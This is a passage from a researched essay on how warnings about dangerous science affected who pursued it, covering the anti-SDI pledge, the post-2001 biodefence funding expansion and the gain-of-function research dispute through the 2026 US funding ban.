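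The pressure on researchers who wanted SDI money seems to have been mild. Some opponents at Cornell first hoped to ban SDI research from the campus but dropped the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, saw no real threat to anyone who wanted to do the work. Between a fifth and a quarter of Cornell's electrical engineering faculty expressed interest in SDI contracts while the petition was circulating. In 1988 one Cornell engineer, J.R. Shealy, was using SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

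### Who did the work

The pledge could affect only a small part of SDI, because universities received very little of the money. The General Accounting Office sorted the programme's contracts for fiscal year 1985 by type of contractor:

| Contractor | Contracts | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses in the United States | 759 | $799.7 million | 83.4% |
| Other nonprofit organisations | 37 | $78.0 million | 8.1% |
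| Energy Department laboratories | 52 | $62.9 million | 6.6% |
| Educational institutions | 66 | $18.6 million | 1.9% |
| Foreign firm | 1 | $0.1 million | 0.0% |

Fiscal year 1985 ended in September, when the pledge was about four months old, so the pledge probably doesn't explain the universities' small share. Even if every university had refused every contract, SDI would have lost less than 2% of the money in the table. Universities may have mattered more than their share of the money, because they train students and sometimes produce ideas that firms do not. But Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic. He also thought only a small percentage of engineers and technical people had signed.

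The programme did not lack academic applicants either. There were about three thousand inquiries in spring 1985 and 66 contracts with educational institutions that fiscal year, or roughly 45 inquiries for each contract. The office expected its research budget to grow from $24 million to about $76 million in 1986. If university contracts had grown at the same rate, there would still have been about 14 inquiries for each one. Many of the people who inquired were probably unsuitable or only curious, but the office could turn to somebody else when a physicist refused. In the laboratory markets described earlier, one person's refusal passed the job to another. The likeliest result here was a similar composition effect, with SDI's academic researchers less critical of the programme than their colleagues were.

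Nobody can trace the universities' share after that. Finley (1988), in *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, told Congress that SDI's records did not identify the type of contractor for 98% of the $4.6 billion committed in fiscal years 1985 to 1987. The type was missing even for most of the 1985 contracts that his office had classified two years before. The records therefore can't be used to tell whether the pledge moved work from campuses to companies.

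The national laboratories took on more SDI work. Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York that did not specialise in weapons, began two SDI projects costing a combined $15.5 million, nearly as much as all educational institutions received from SDI in fiscal year 1985. At Argonne, near Chicago, funding rose for SDI and for research on verifying arms treaties, while support for energy and environmental programmes fell. SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research while more physicists signed petitions.

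Laboratory staff had little say over where their funding came from, and some would have had to resign in order to refuse SDI money. In 1986, opponents of SDI organised a petition for scientists in government and industry that asked Congress to limit the programme but did not include a pledge. So nobody asked the people who did most of the SDI work to refuse it, though they would have had the most to lose by doing so.

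Some military research had already shifted to other universities during the Vietnam War, when protests made elite universities wary of military contracts and the Pentagon was trying to spread its money more widely. According to Bridger, Project THEMIS gave $88 million to universities in 42 states over three years. One scholar she cites thinks campus protest was an important reason for the project, though the government also wanted to strengthen weaker universities. Northeastern University in Boston courted defence companies by promising students free of "extremist attitudes", yet in 1985 at least half of its physics faculty signed the pledge.

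The signers also hoped to persuade Congress to stop supporting SDI, but Congress appropriated nearly $7.4 billion for the programme between fiscal years 1984 and 1987, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). Congress gave less each year than the administration requested. The physicists' opposition may have contributed to these cuts, but Congress also heard from its own technical advisers, who doubted that SDI could protect the whole population.

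### The cost of refusing

A signature meant much less from someone who would never have applied for SDI money. Most of Princeton's mathematicians had probably never considered working on missile defence, and SDI's 17 research areas would have excluded many theoretical physicists. Engineers were more likely to have skills the programme wanted, and at Illinois they were slower to sign than physicists.

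Other signers did give something up. The Crimson's editorial noted that many of the most prominent could have used the money for research in their own fields. At Princeton, Elliott Lieb, a professor of physics and mathematics, said that refusing would probably hurt individual researchers. His colleague Peter Meyers said the military was "where the money is these days". Both men were defending the petition, so they had reason to stress the sacrifice, but the growth of the Pentagon's budget makes their claim believable. The signers most likely to have changed their plans were the many who, by Bridger's account, ordinarily took other military money. They had no general objection to the Pentagon and could well have applied to SDI had they not signed.

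Not all of the signers' refusals count as deterrence, because someone who turns down work as hopeless is not responding to a warning that it is dangerous. The Harvard physicist Sheldon Glashow thought his colleagues saw the idea of a foolproof shield as an insult to their scientific judgement more than to their morals. The pledge gave both futility and danger as reasons, and a signature does not show which mattered more to the signer.

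Young physicists who refused defence work could lose more than professors, because they were giving up jobs, not just a source of grants. Susanne Ellis, who surveyed new physics graduates for the American Institute of Physics, noticed more and more complaints in 1985 and 1986 about the scarcity of jobs outside defence. A typical respondent said the job search was hard because they did not want "to do defense-related work". But the survey did not establish whether campaigners' warnings had influenced these graduates, and the share of employed graduates who joined the military hardly changed, from 24% to 23% in a year.

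Some people who were already building weapons ignored the warnings or became surer of their work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, whose work Bridger cites, studied scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, where protesters against nuclear weapons held daily vigils at the gates. He concluded that the protests strengthened many employees' belief that their work prevented war.

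A few did leave. Peter Hagelstein, who designed the X-ray laser that had helped inspire SDI, resigned from Livermore and took an untenured post at MIT, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*. His motives are less clear than those of Richard Ruquist, who explained in print why he left. Ruquist had begun working on missile defence at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1966, partly because he hoped a shield would help control the nuclear arms race. Fear of nuclear weapons had thus helped draw him into work on another technology that his colleagues would later call dangerous. He writes in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars--And A Good Job* (Ruquist, 1988) that scores of technical analyses convinced him that defences in space were a terrible mistake.

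On 28 February 1987 Ruquist resigned from a major SDI contractor to criticise the programme in public. His own calculations, rather than the pledge, seem to have changed his mind. Thousands of academics had by then promised not to take SDI's money, but he thought he might be the first person to leave the defence industry to speak out against the programme.

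## Bioterrorism warnings and the expansion of pathogen research, 2001–2010

American officials who warned about bioterrorism wanted scientists to take government money to develop vaccines and drugs against the germs a terrorist might use, whereas the physicists who opposed missile defence had asked their colleagues to refuse government money. Most of the scientists who accepted worked on defences rather than weapons, but they needed the same germs a weapon maker would need, so the warnings increased the number of people who handled those germs.

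### Money after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and to journalists. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died.

Officials had worried about such an attack for years. In 1995 an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail. No law then prohibited him from having them (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). The next year Congress ordered controls on the transfer of "select agents", listed germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Morse, who worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), co-chaired the committee that designed the controls.

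These early warnings moved little money. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which is part of the NIH, had no biodefence grants in 1996 and 95 in 2001. After the letters, its biodefence budget rose almost fortyfold in four years, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005):

| Fiscal year | Biodefence budget | Rest of NIAID's budget | Biodefence research grants | Other research grants |
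|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2002 | $187 million | $2,153 million | 190 | 3,398 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (estimated grants) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

Over the same period the NIH budget outside biodefence grew by 31%, from $20.5 billion to $26.7 billion. Between 1997 and 2001 NIAID added about 15 biodefence grants a year. At that pace it would have had about 155 in 2005 instead of 887, so neither the earlier trend nor the general growth of the NIH explains much of the increase in grants.

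Some of the increase was relabelling, because NIAID had previously funded anthrax and plague research from its general microbiology budget. Biodefence money also covered common infections such as salmonella and drug-resistant tuberculosis, so not every new grant holder worked on a pathogen likely to be used as a weapon.

The attack clearly influenced Congress more than the warnings had, but it might have had less effect if politicians had never heard that such an attack was possible.

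The money attracted university scientists, who depend on grants, more than it did large drug companies. In 2004 the government committed $5.6 billion over ten years to buy new medicines against biological agents. Two years later, Brian Finlay of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, judged that the offer had not attracted the big firms. The government awarded a small California company a contract worth nearly $1 billion for an anthrax vaccine, but later cancelled it.

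### More laboratories and more staff

American laboratories that handle germs use biosafety levels much like those in the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. Level 3 (BSL-3) is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease, such as anthrax in experiments that spread it through the air. Level 4 (BSL-4) is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola.

Congress's audit agency, by then called the Government Accountability Office, traced the growth of these laboratories to the 2001 attacks. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) gives figures for the institutions that had registered with the CDC to keep select agents:

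| | 2004 | 2008 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions with BSL-3 laboratories | 150 | 242 | 61% |
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 228% |
| BSL-3 laboratories at universities | 120 | 474 | 295% |
| People with approved access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | 24% |
| People with approved access at universities | 2,309 | 3,110 | 35% |

The number of laboratories more than tripled while the number of people rose by only a quarter. An institution could count a single room as a laboratory, and many of the new rooms probably went to scientists who already had approval. The staff figures also include maintenance, security and computer workers, and some of the scientists may never have used their access.

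But the count starts in 2004, more than a year after the funding began, so it probably misses the first new arrivals. State public health laboratories, whose figures start earlier, had 69 BSL-3 laboratories in 2001 and 139 in 2003.

The number of American BSL-4 laboratories began to grow before the attacks. For most of the previous 50 years, only two institutions had them, but three more opened theirs between 1990 and 2000. Seven laboratories were operating by June 2009, and GAO expected 13 once those planned or under construction opened.

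### The microbiologists' open letter

Some microbiologists objected to the money. In March 2005 Altman, Bassler and colleagues told the NIH's director, in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, that biodefence was drawing funds, institutions and researchers away from work on more important germs. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. All of them had received NIH grants in bacteriology or mycology or had helped to award them, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. According to Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding*, they made up more than half of the scientists working on bacterial and fungal pathogens.

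The signers included Jon Beckwith, who had denounced his own isolation of a gene in 1969, and Allan Campbell, who had proposed making the recombinant DNA rules voluntary. They complained mainly that the work did too little for public health, rather than that it was dangerous. By their count, grants for model microbes unrelated to biodefence had fallen 41% since 2001, while money for rare bacteria such as anthrax had grown fifteenfold (UCSF, 2005).

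NIAID replied on 17 March that Congress had added the biodefence money to the institute's budget without taking it from other research. It said the government had already decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence, and that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security would have received the money if the NIH had not. NIAID also disputed the letter's calculations, saying the signers had counted grants from only four review panels, although 30 panels were reviewing work on bacterial physiology by 2004, and had compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter.

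If the 41% came from comparing those unequal periods, correcting for the missing months would reduce it only to about 32%. Counting only four panels was a more serious mistake. But NIAID's chart of rising grants in bacterial physiology included grants paid for with biodefence money, so it does not show that work on harmless model bacteria held up. NIAID's figures do show that its grants outside biodefence fell by about 6% between 2003 and 2005, which it blamed on inflation and a budget that had stopped growing.

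Both sides may have been right, since biodefence could bring new money into microbiology and still attract people who would otherwise have studied something else. Asked whether it worried about researchers leaving other fields, NIAID did not deny that they were moving. It answered that biodefence gave experienced scientists new questions to work on and "created new training and research opportunities for early career scientists". It compared the shift to influenza experts turning to SARS when that disease appeared.

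The dispute drew in people outside the universities. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that 77 scientists at the NIH's own laboratories made similar criticisms and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005), a Washington Post editorial sided with the government and accused the signers of failing to understand what security officials were saying about al-Qaeda.

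### New laws for anthrax and Ebola research

Congress also made the work harder. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 banned certain people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from possessing select agents. A second law in 2002 required every institution that kept these agents to register, and the FBI checked the background of everyone who needed access. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a University of Connecticut graduate student who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed. According to Morse, more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on select agents rather than comply.

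Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, studied scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002 to find out how the laws affected the field as a whole. They counted the papers published each year, the scientists who wrote them and the authors new to the field, and used joint authorship to map which institutions worked together. For comparison, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. They also interviewed researchers by telephone.

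The research appeared to grow after 2002, judging by the numbers of papers, authors and newcomers. It also spread to more institutions, although the laws had been expected to concentrate it in a few. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased on Ebola but fell in the part of anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

Each paper, however, cost much more. Morse gives the average number of papers for every million dollars of research funding:

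| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws cannot have caused the whole rise. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Morse objected that animal experiments in high containment are expensive and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. These objections are sensible, although he had helped write the original controls and so had some reason to defend them. New grants also take years to produce papers, so a field would look inefficient just after its budget jumped.

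The rules caused some of the extra cost. In a survey from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had spent research money on security improvements. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that getting clearance for a BSL-4 laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training at BSL-3. Hensley accepted this as "the price of doing business". Martin Hugh-Jones, a retired anthrax expert from Louisiana State University, complained that it was becoming "grossly impossible to do meaningful research".

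The rules made the work slower and more expensive, but they did not stop newcomers from entering the field. More authors also left, and Dias and colleagues did not see the same turnover among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed subject after finishing their degrees. If so, they may have left as a normal career step, or because the money had brought in many students at once, rather than because of the paperwork.

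Anthrax and Ebola research received a surge in funding and new rules at about the same time, while *Klebsiella* research received neither. The comparison can therefore show that anthrax and Ebola research changed in a way that ordinary microbiology did not, but not whether the money or the rules were responsible. Morse reports that the influx of newcomers remained after the team allowed for funding. If that is right, the sense of urgency may have attracted some people by itself, though the researchers admitted that their funding data were weak.

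### An al-Qaeda message of 1999

Warnings about bioterrorism also reached potential terrorists. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, its military chief, about a book he was reading on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that his side had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns". The two men started a small weapons programme the next month. The Combating Terrorism Center (2010) at the US Military Academy quotes the message, which came from a computer found in Kabul.

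This is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague at the time and had no obvious reason to credit his enemies. But he was listing points he had found useful in the book, so the history may come from the book's author rather than from him. He also did not name any particular warning.

Harmouch (2026) describes acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a longstanding ambition of al-Qaeda and notes that Osama bin Laden called it a religious duty. An organisation that wanted such weapons for religious reasons would probably have considered biological ones sooner or later. The warnings may have led al-Qaeda to consider them earlier or made them seem more promising than the alternatives, but one sentence in a message cannot show how much effect the warnings had.

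### The suspect in the anthrax case

Investigators eventually looked for the sender of the anthrax letters among American biodefence scientists. In August 2008 the FBI alleged that the "sole culprit" was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers. After the attacks, the institute assigned him to analyse spores from the letters, and he advised the FBI during the early months of its investigation. In 2003 he and two colleagues received the Pentagon's highest civilian award for their work on the vaccine.

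The case never went to trial, because Ivins had killed himself a few days before the FBI named him. Geneticists had compared the spores in the letters with laboratory samples. The University of Maryland BioPark, where some of these geneticists worked, credited the research with narrowing the pool of suspects, but a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins had hoped to rescue a struggling vaccine programme. They had a strong circumstantial case that he had the opportunity and skill, but much weaker evidence of this motive.

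If the FBI was right, a biodefence researcher carried out the attack that led to the field's expansion. He had entered the field long before 2001, so the new money did not recruit him, and one alleged attacker among the thousands of people who had worked with these germs would be a very low rate. But the expansion gave more people access to the germs, and some intelligence agencies told GAO that insiders could misuse the new laboratories. GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for assessing that threat in advance, or for counting all the country's BSL-3 laboratories. The CDC programme that inspected registered laboratories grew only from 25 inspectors in 2004 to 28 in 2008, while the number of BSL-3 laboratories it had to check more than tripled.

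Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the authorities 727 reports of lost or released agents, and none involved a theft. GAO warned, however, that inventories of biological agents are difficult to control, so a small theft by someone with approved access might have gone unreported.

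## Enhanced viruses and mirror life, 2011–2026

NIAID, the American institute whose biodefence budget had soared after the anthrax letters, also paid for two bird flu experiments that some scientists thought too dangerous. The dispute over them began in 2011. It led to a voluntary halt, a three-year pause in federal funding, a system of secret reviews and, in July 2026, a ban on federal money for what the US government calls "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

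Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, and the dispute concerns the few experiments that make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. The virologist Michael Imperiale thinks that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do such work, and only a handful in the United States, so warnings about it had few researchers to deter. Many more people study influenza and coronaviruses without doing these experiments, and the warnings affected them too.

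### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands each found that an altered version could spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for humans. They argued that the virus might change in the same way in nature and that health officials should prepare for it. Critics feared that a terrorist might copy the work or that an accident might start a pandemic.

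Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, to review both. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had ever withheld the results of publicly funded research after they were submitted to a journal.

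The board at first wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the exact mutations. David Relman, a microbiologist on the board, told The New Atlantis (*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*) that this would have meant "alerting the world" to the danger while withholding the details a skilled reader would need. Leaving out the mutations could not have removed the attention hazard, because the published conclusions would still have advertised the idea.

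In early 2012 officials called the board to a meeting near Washington to look at new drafts. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that a foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email. The heads of the NIH and NIAID, which had funded the research, argued for publishing in full. The board voted to do so, though Relman dissented. Imperiale, another board member, found the public health argument convincing, but afterwards, exhausted at the airport, he wondered, "what if something bad does happen?"

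In January 2012, the influenza researchers announced a voluntary halt to the disputed work. The halt lasted a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. As with the recombinant DNA moratorium, the scientists who did the experiments agreed to pause them and intended to resume.

### The dispute of 2014

The first arguments were mostly about publication, but Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, asked whether anyone should do the experiments at all. In 2014 he and a co-author used records of infections among laboratory workers to argue that each study carried a small but real chance of starting a pandemic. They also described safer ways to get much of the same information. Some virologists replied that they had misread the records. Kawaoka said his work had already proved useful by showing that countries should stockpile bird flu vaccines.

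That July Lipsitch helped gather about 20 people, most of them academics, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to call for a moratorium, but others thought that would be hostile to experiments in general, so they settled on a statement asking for a rigorous assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it. Hundreds also signed a response from Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, and his allies. Their statement, called Scientists for Science, expressed confidence in existing safety standards.

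Edelmann (2017) found that working in virology or immunology predicted support for enhanced-virus research better than working in a field such as public health predicted opposition. The supporters belonged to a close community that was probably familiar with the safety rules and trusted them, while the opponents were scattered across many specialities. Most of the people issuing the warning therefore had no such experiments to give up, and most of those who did the experiments, or might have, rejected the warning.

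Accidents helped the critics. In June 2014 dozens of employees at a CDC laboratory may have been exposed to anthrax. On 1 July six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storeroom at the NIH, and soon afterwards the public learned that the CDC had mistakenly shipped a dangerous flu virus. The government announced a funding pause on 17 October, and *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* calls this a response to the accidents. But the accidents were failures of storage, shipping and handling, and none came from an experiment to make a virus more dangerous. They explain why the government acted when it did, but without the critics' campaign it would have had little reason to act against this kind of research.

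The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, applauded the pause in a paper reproduced in NIH's *Combined Public Comment Nov 2014* (2014).

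The table lists the main steps from the first halt to the ban:

| Date | Measure | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Voluntary halt by influenza researchers | Stopped the disputed H5N1 experiments for about a year |
| October 2014 | Pause in federal funding | Stopped new money for the disputed work on three kinds of virus until 2017 |
| 2017 | Review by a government committee with secret membership | Allowed the work case by case; the committee had vetted three projects by 2023 |
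| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Banned federal money for such work on any pathogen |

### What young virologists said

Julie Pfeiffer, a virologist, asked graduate students and postdoctoral researchers whether the debate and the pause had changed their plans, and published the results in January 2015. More than a quarter said they were less likely to work on influenza, SARS or MERS in future. Only 5% said they were more likely to, and half had not changed their plans. About 15% had not intended to study viruses anyway. Among the rest, roughly three in ten were less likely to work on these viruses.

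This is the most direct evidence from any of the cases so far, because Pfeiffer asked people who were still choosing, but it is not strong. The poll was informal, and trainees who were upset about the pause had more reason to answer it than those who had hardly noticed. *Additional Interview Data* (Meyer and Casagrande, 2016) cites the percentages but does not give the number of people who answered. Pfeiffer also published within three months of the pause, when nobody knew how long it would last, and she recorded what people expected to do rather than what they did. Still, for every trainee who had become keener, at least five had become less keen. A biased sample could exaggerate that ratio, but the bias would have to be very large to reverse it.

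Meyer and Casagrande worked for Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm that was assessing the risks and benefits of the research for the government. The firm interviewed 86 people, including graduate students, senior scientists, officials and people in industry, so fewer than 86 were virologists. Some researchers said they would stay in the field whatever the government decided, but many others said they had become much less keen to study these viruses, with or without gain-of-function methods.

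Their reasons were mostly about careers. A pause could add years to a doctorate, and a small laboratory with one line of research might not survive it. Several laboratory heads would not put trainees on gain-of-function projects, so some young scientists had no choice. Postdoctoral researchers suspected universities would prefer to hire people from uncontroversial fields. Others complained that journals asked for experiments the pause forbade, or that the press had demonised them. Meyer and Casagrande record nobody who had decided the experiments were too dangerous, though anyone who had might have left before the interviews.

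A woman who managed a high-containment laboratory said that the share of her time spent training newcomers had fallen from 70% to about 5% since 2012, because new researchers had stopped joining. This was only one laboratory, and its age may explain part of the fall, since a new laboratory trains many people when it opens and fewer later. The report doesn't give the laboratory's age. According to the report, several institutions also had fewer trainees than before, and some laboratory heads found it harder to attract good students.

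Other parts of the interviews suggest that the bird flu controversy added to an older problem. Young scientists already working in high containment or with select agents did not want to continue when they started their own laboratories. They blamed paperwork that predated the pause, much of it from bioterrorism laws passed after the anthrax letters.

The people Gryphon interviewed also had a reason to make the losses sound bad. The government was deciding whether to lift the pause, and one of the best arguments for lifting it was that young talent was leaving. Meyer and Casagrande interviewed no hiring committees or university administrators, who could have confirmed the fears about jobs.

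### Why Troy Sutton stopped

Troy Sutton, the Pennsylvania State University virologist who gave up proposing ferret experiments, had kept working in the field through earlier controversies. He was training in a leading bird flu laboratory when the 2011 dispute broke out. When the pause came in 2014, he had just finished bird flu studies at the University of Maryland that some scientists had criticised, and he told his wife it might be time to leave academic research. But the government lifted the pause in 2017, and he opened his own laboratory the same year.

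In 2018 Sutton proposed to study a bird flu strain called H7N9, which was then killing about 40% of the people it was known to infect. A panel of scientists recommended the project for funding. It became the third project to go to the secret committee, which reported in February 2020 that it was satisfied apart from a few clarifications. By the time Sutton sent these in that summer, Covid had arrived and some people suspected that the virus had leaked from a Wuhan laboratory that had received NIH money. His contact at the NIH told him by telephone that the agency would not fund the ferret work. Sutton recalled in the *New York Times* article reprinted by the NZ Herald that the official said there was "a lot of controversy about this kind of work in the news right now". But Emily Erbelding, an NIH official, told the newspaper that the proposal had needed more review and had come in near the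 busy end of the financial year.

In September 2021 the NIH paid for a version of the experiments that used a weakened virus and no live animals. Sutton thought it was less risky and less informative than the original. Some other scientists thought the original experiments might not have produced enough knowledge to justify their risk. The work shifted to a safer method, which Lipsitch had recommended in 2014.

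The warnings never convinced Sutton that his experiments were wrong. He gives a warning of his own, about a natural pandemic. "This freight train is coming," he told the newspaper. His argument resembles the rival argument, with nature in the place of Hitler or the Soviet Union. Fear of natural pandemics may lead researchers to enter the field, so warnings about disease can recruit the same people whom warnings about laboratories later discourage. Sutton also had a personal reason to take up virology. His mother died of cancer in a Vancouver hospital when he was 12, and he later trained there.

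If his account of the telephone call is right, stigma affected officials at the NIH more than it affected him. He stopped because of the length and cost of the reviews. Other virologists tell similar stories. The *Times* reporters spoke to nearly two dozen, who described a retreat from sensitive experiments across the profession. Some had stopped proposing such work because plans sat for months in reviews that nobody would explain to them. University administrators asked one researcher to take his name off a study he had done with colleagues in China.

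Undark describes a scientist who asked the NIH in February 2022 for money to study mutations in the Covid virus. The reviewers liked the proposal but sent it to the secret committee. The team spent hundreds of hours on the paperwork, and the committee turned them down in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

Seema Lakdawala had cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she started a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later, the university's biosafety officers brought the police to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses, and the FBI called her. She says the university eventually admitted that the viruses weren't dangerous. The university says it followed the proper procedures. Lakdawala, who has since moved to Emory University, now avoids such work. "I don't need to hire a lawyer or have the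 FBI call me," she told Undark.

Delay and the risk of losing funding therefore seem to have deterred more virologists than conscience or shame did. But these obstacles were themselves a result of the warnings. Critics persuaded the government, which controlled the funding, that the research was dangerous. The government then imposed the 2014 pause and the 2017 reviews, and virologists responded to those restrictions. The *Times* article cannot show how large the effect was, since reporters looking for a retreat will naturally speak to people who have retreated, and some of those people insisted on anonymity. The committee's record fits their account, though a count of three projects in about six years could also mean that the rules covered very little.

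Gryphon's interviewees pointed out that large laboratories with several projects can wait out a pause, while small ones with a single focus cannot. Pauses therefore probably shift the makeup of the field from beginners toward well-funded veterans. The interviews offer no evidence that the people who left were more cautious than those who stayed.

### Work that moved and work the critics wanted stopped

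Several postdoctoral researchers Gryphon interviewed were strongly considering jobs abroad. A 2016 editorial, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, warned that the longer the pause lasted, the more likely important work was to go undone or move elsewhere. Two years later, *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* noted that the American restrictions did not bind other countries or other funders, and that much of the research was done outside the United States.

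Counts of how many people or projects moved are hard to find. The US government can also restrict work outside its jurisdiction when it funds that work, which limits how much could have moved. The NIH had supported both of the 2011 experiments, including Fouchier's in the Netherlands, so a pause in federal funding could affect a Dutch laboratory too. Work can continue through such a pause only if someone else pays for it. With only about a dozen laboratories doing the most disputed experiments, though, even two or three moves abroad would be a large share of the field.

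Some critics see the retreat as a success. Lipsitch told the *Times* that he would like to see less politics in science, but he could not complain if legitimate criticism influenced the agencies that fund research. "Ultimately, they are spending tax dollars," he said. Anyone who thinks an experiment could start a pandemic will be glad if a young virologist chooses a different one, and will not consider that a loss of talent.

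That is a good answer for the handful of experiments Lipsitch objected to, but a weaker one for everything else that stopped. The pause held up a grant of Christopher Brooke's at the University of Illinois, although he describes the flu strain he was using as low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all his laboratory work on ordinary seasonal flu. Some institutions read the rules so cautiously that, in Gryphon's judgement, they probably halted projects unnecessarily. A biotechnology company stopped even studies that the government had exempted, because it feared bad publicity. More than a quarter of the trainees in Pfeiffer's poll had become less likely to study these viruses, though some of them might have found vaccines and treatments.

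Covid makes the evidence from after 2020 harder to interpret. It gave the critics a possible example of the catastrophe they had warned about, and Republican senators a reason to attack virus research. It also increased the number of virology proposals, which Erbelding thinks may have made the reviews seem slower than they were. The pandemic therefore probably drew some people to the field, while the argument about Covid's origin drove others away. The Gryphon interviews and Pfeiffer's poll are better evidence of the warnings' own effect because both predate the pandemic.

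### The ban on federal money

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work, and ordered a new policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article republished on a Chinese news site, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some concerned antibodies. Critics of the bird flu experiments would probably have chosen very different projects.

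*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, applies to any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, whereas earlier rules covered listed agents or pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It bans federal money for research that could seriously damage society by, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new species. It also bans re-creating extinct pathogens. Research that might have such a result needs approval from an independent review body. A scientist or university that fails to report a problem can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not cover private research, because that would require a new law.

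Officials planned to implement the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It is unclear whether they did. The policy gives funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to universities, but its opening section allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027, for departments' own guidance. No news report that agencies had issued the guidance seems to have appeared by early December. Any delay made little difference to scientists whose projects the government had already suspended, because NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice sent out on 28 July, says that their work must stay paused until the agency has set its own requirements.

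Even people who had asked for tighter rules were uneasy. According to the article on Huxiu, Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, thought the policy might turn out too lax or too strict, depending on how officials applied it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was designed to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safe facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

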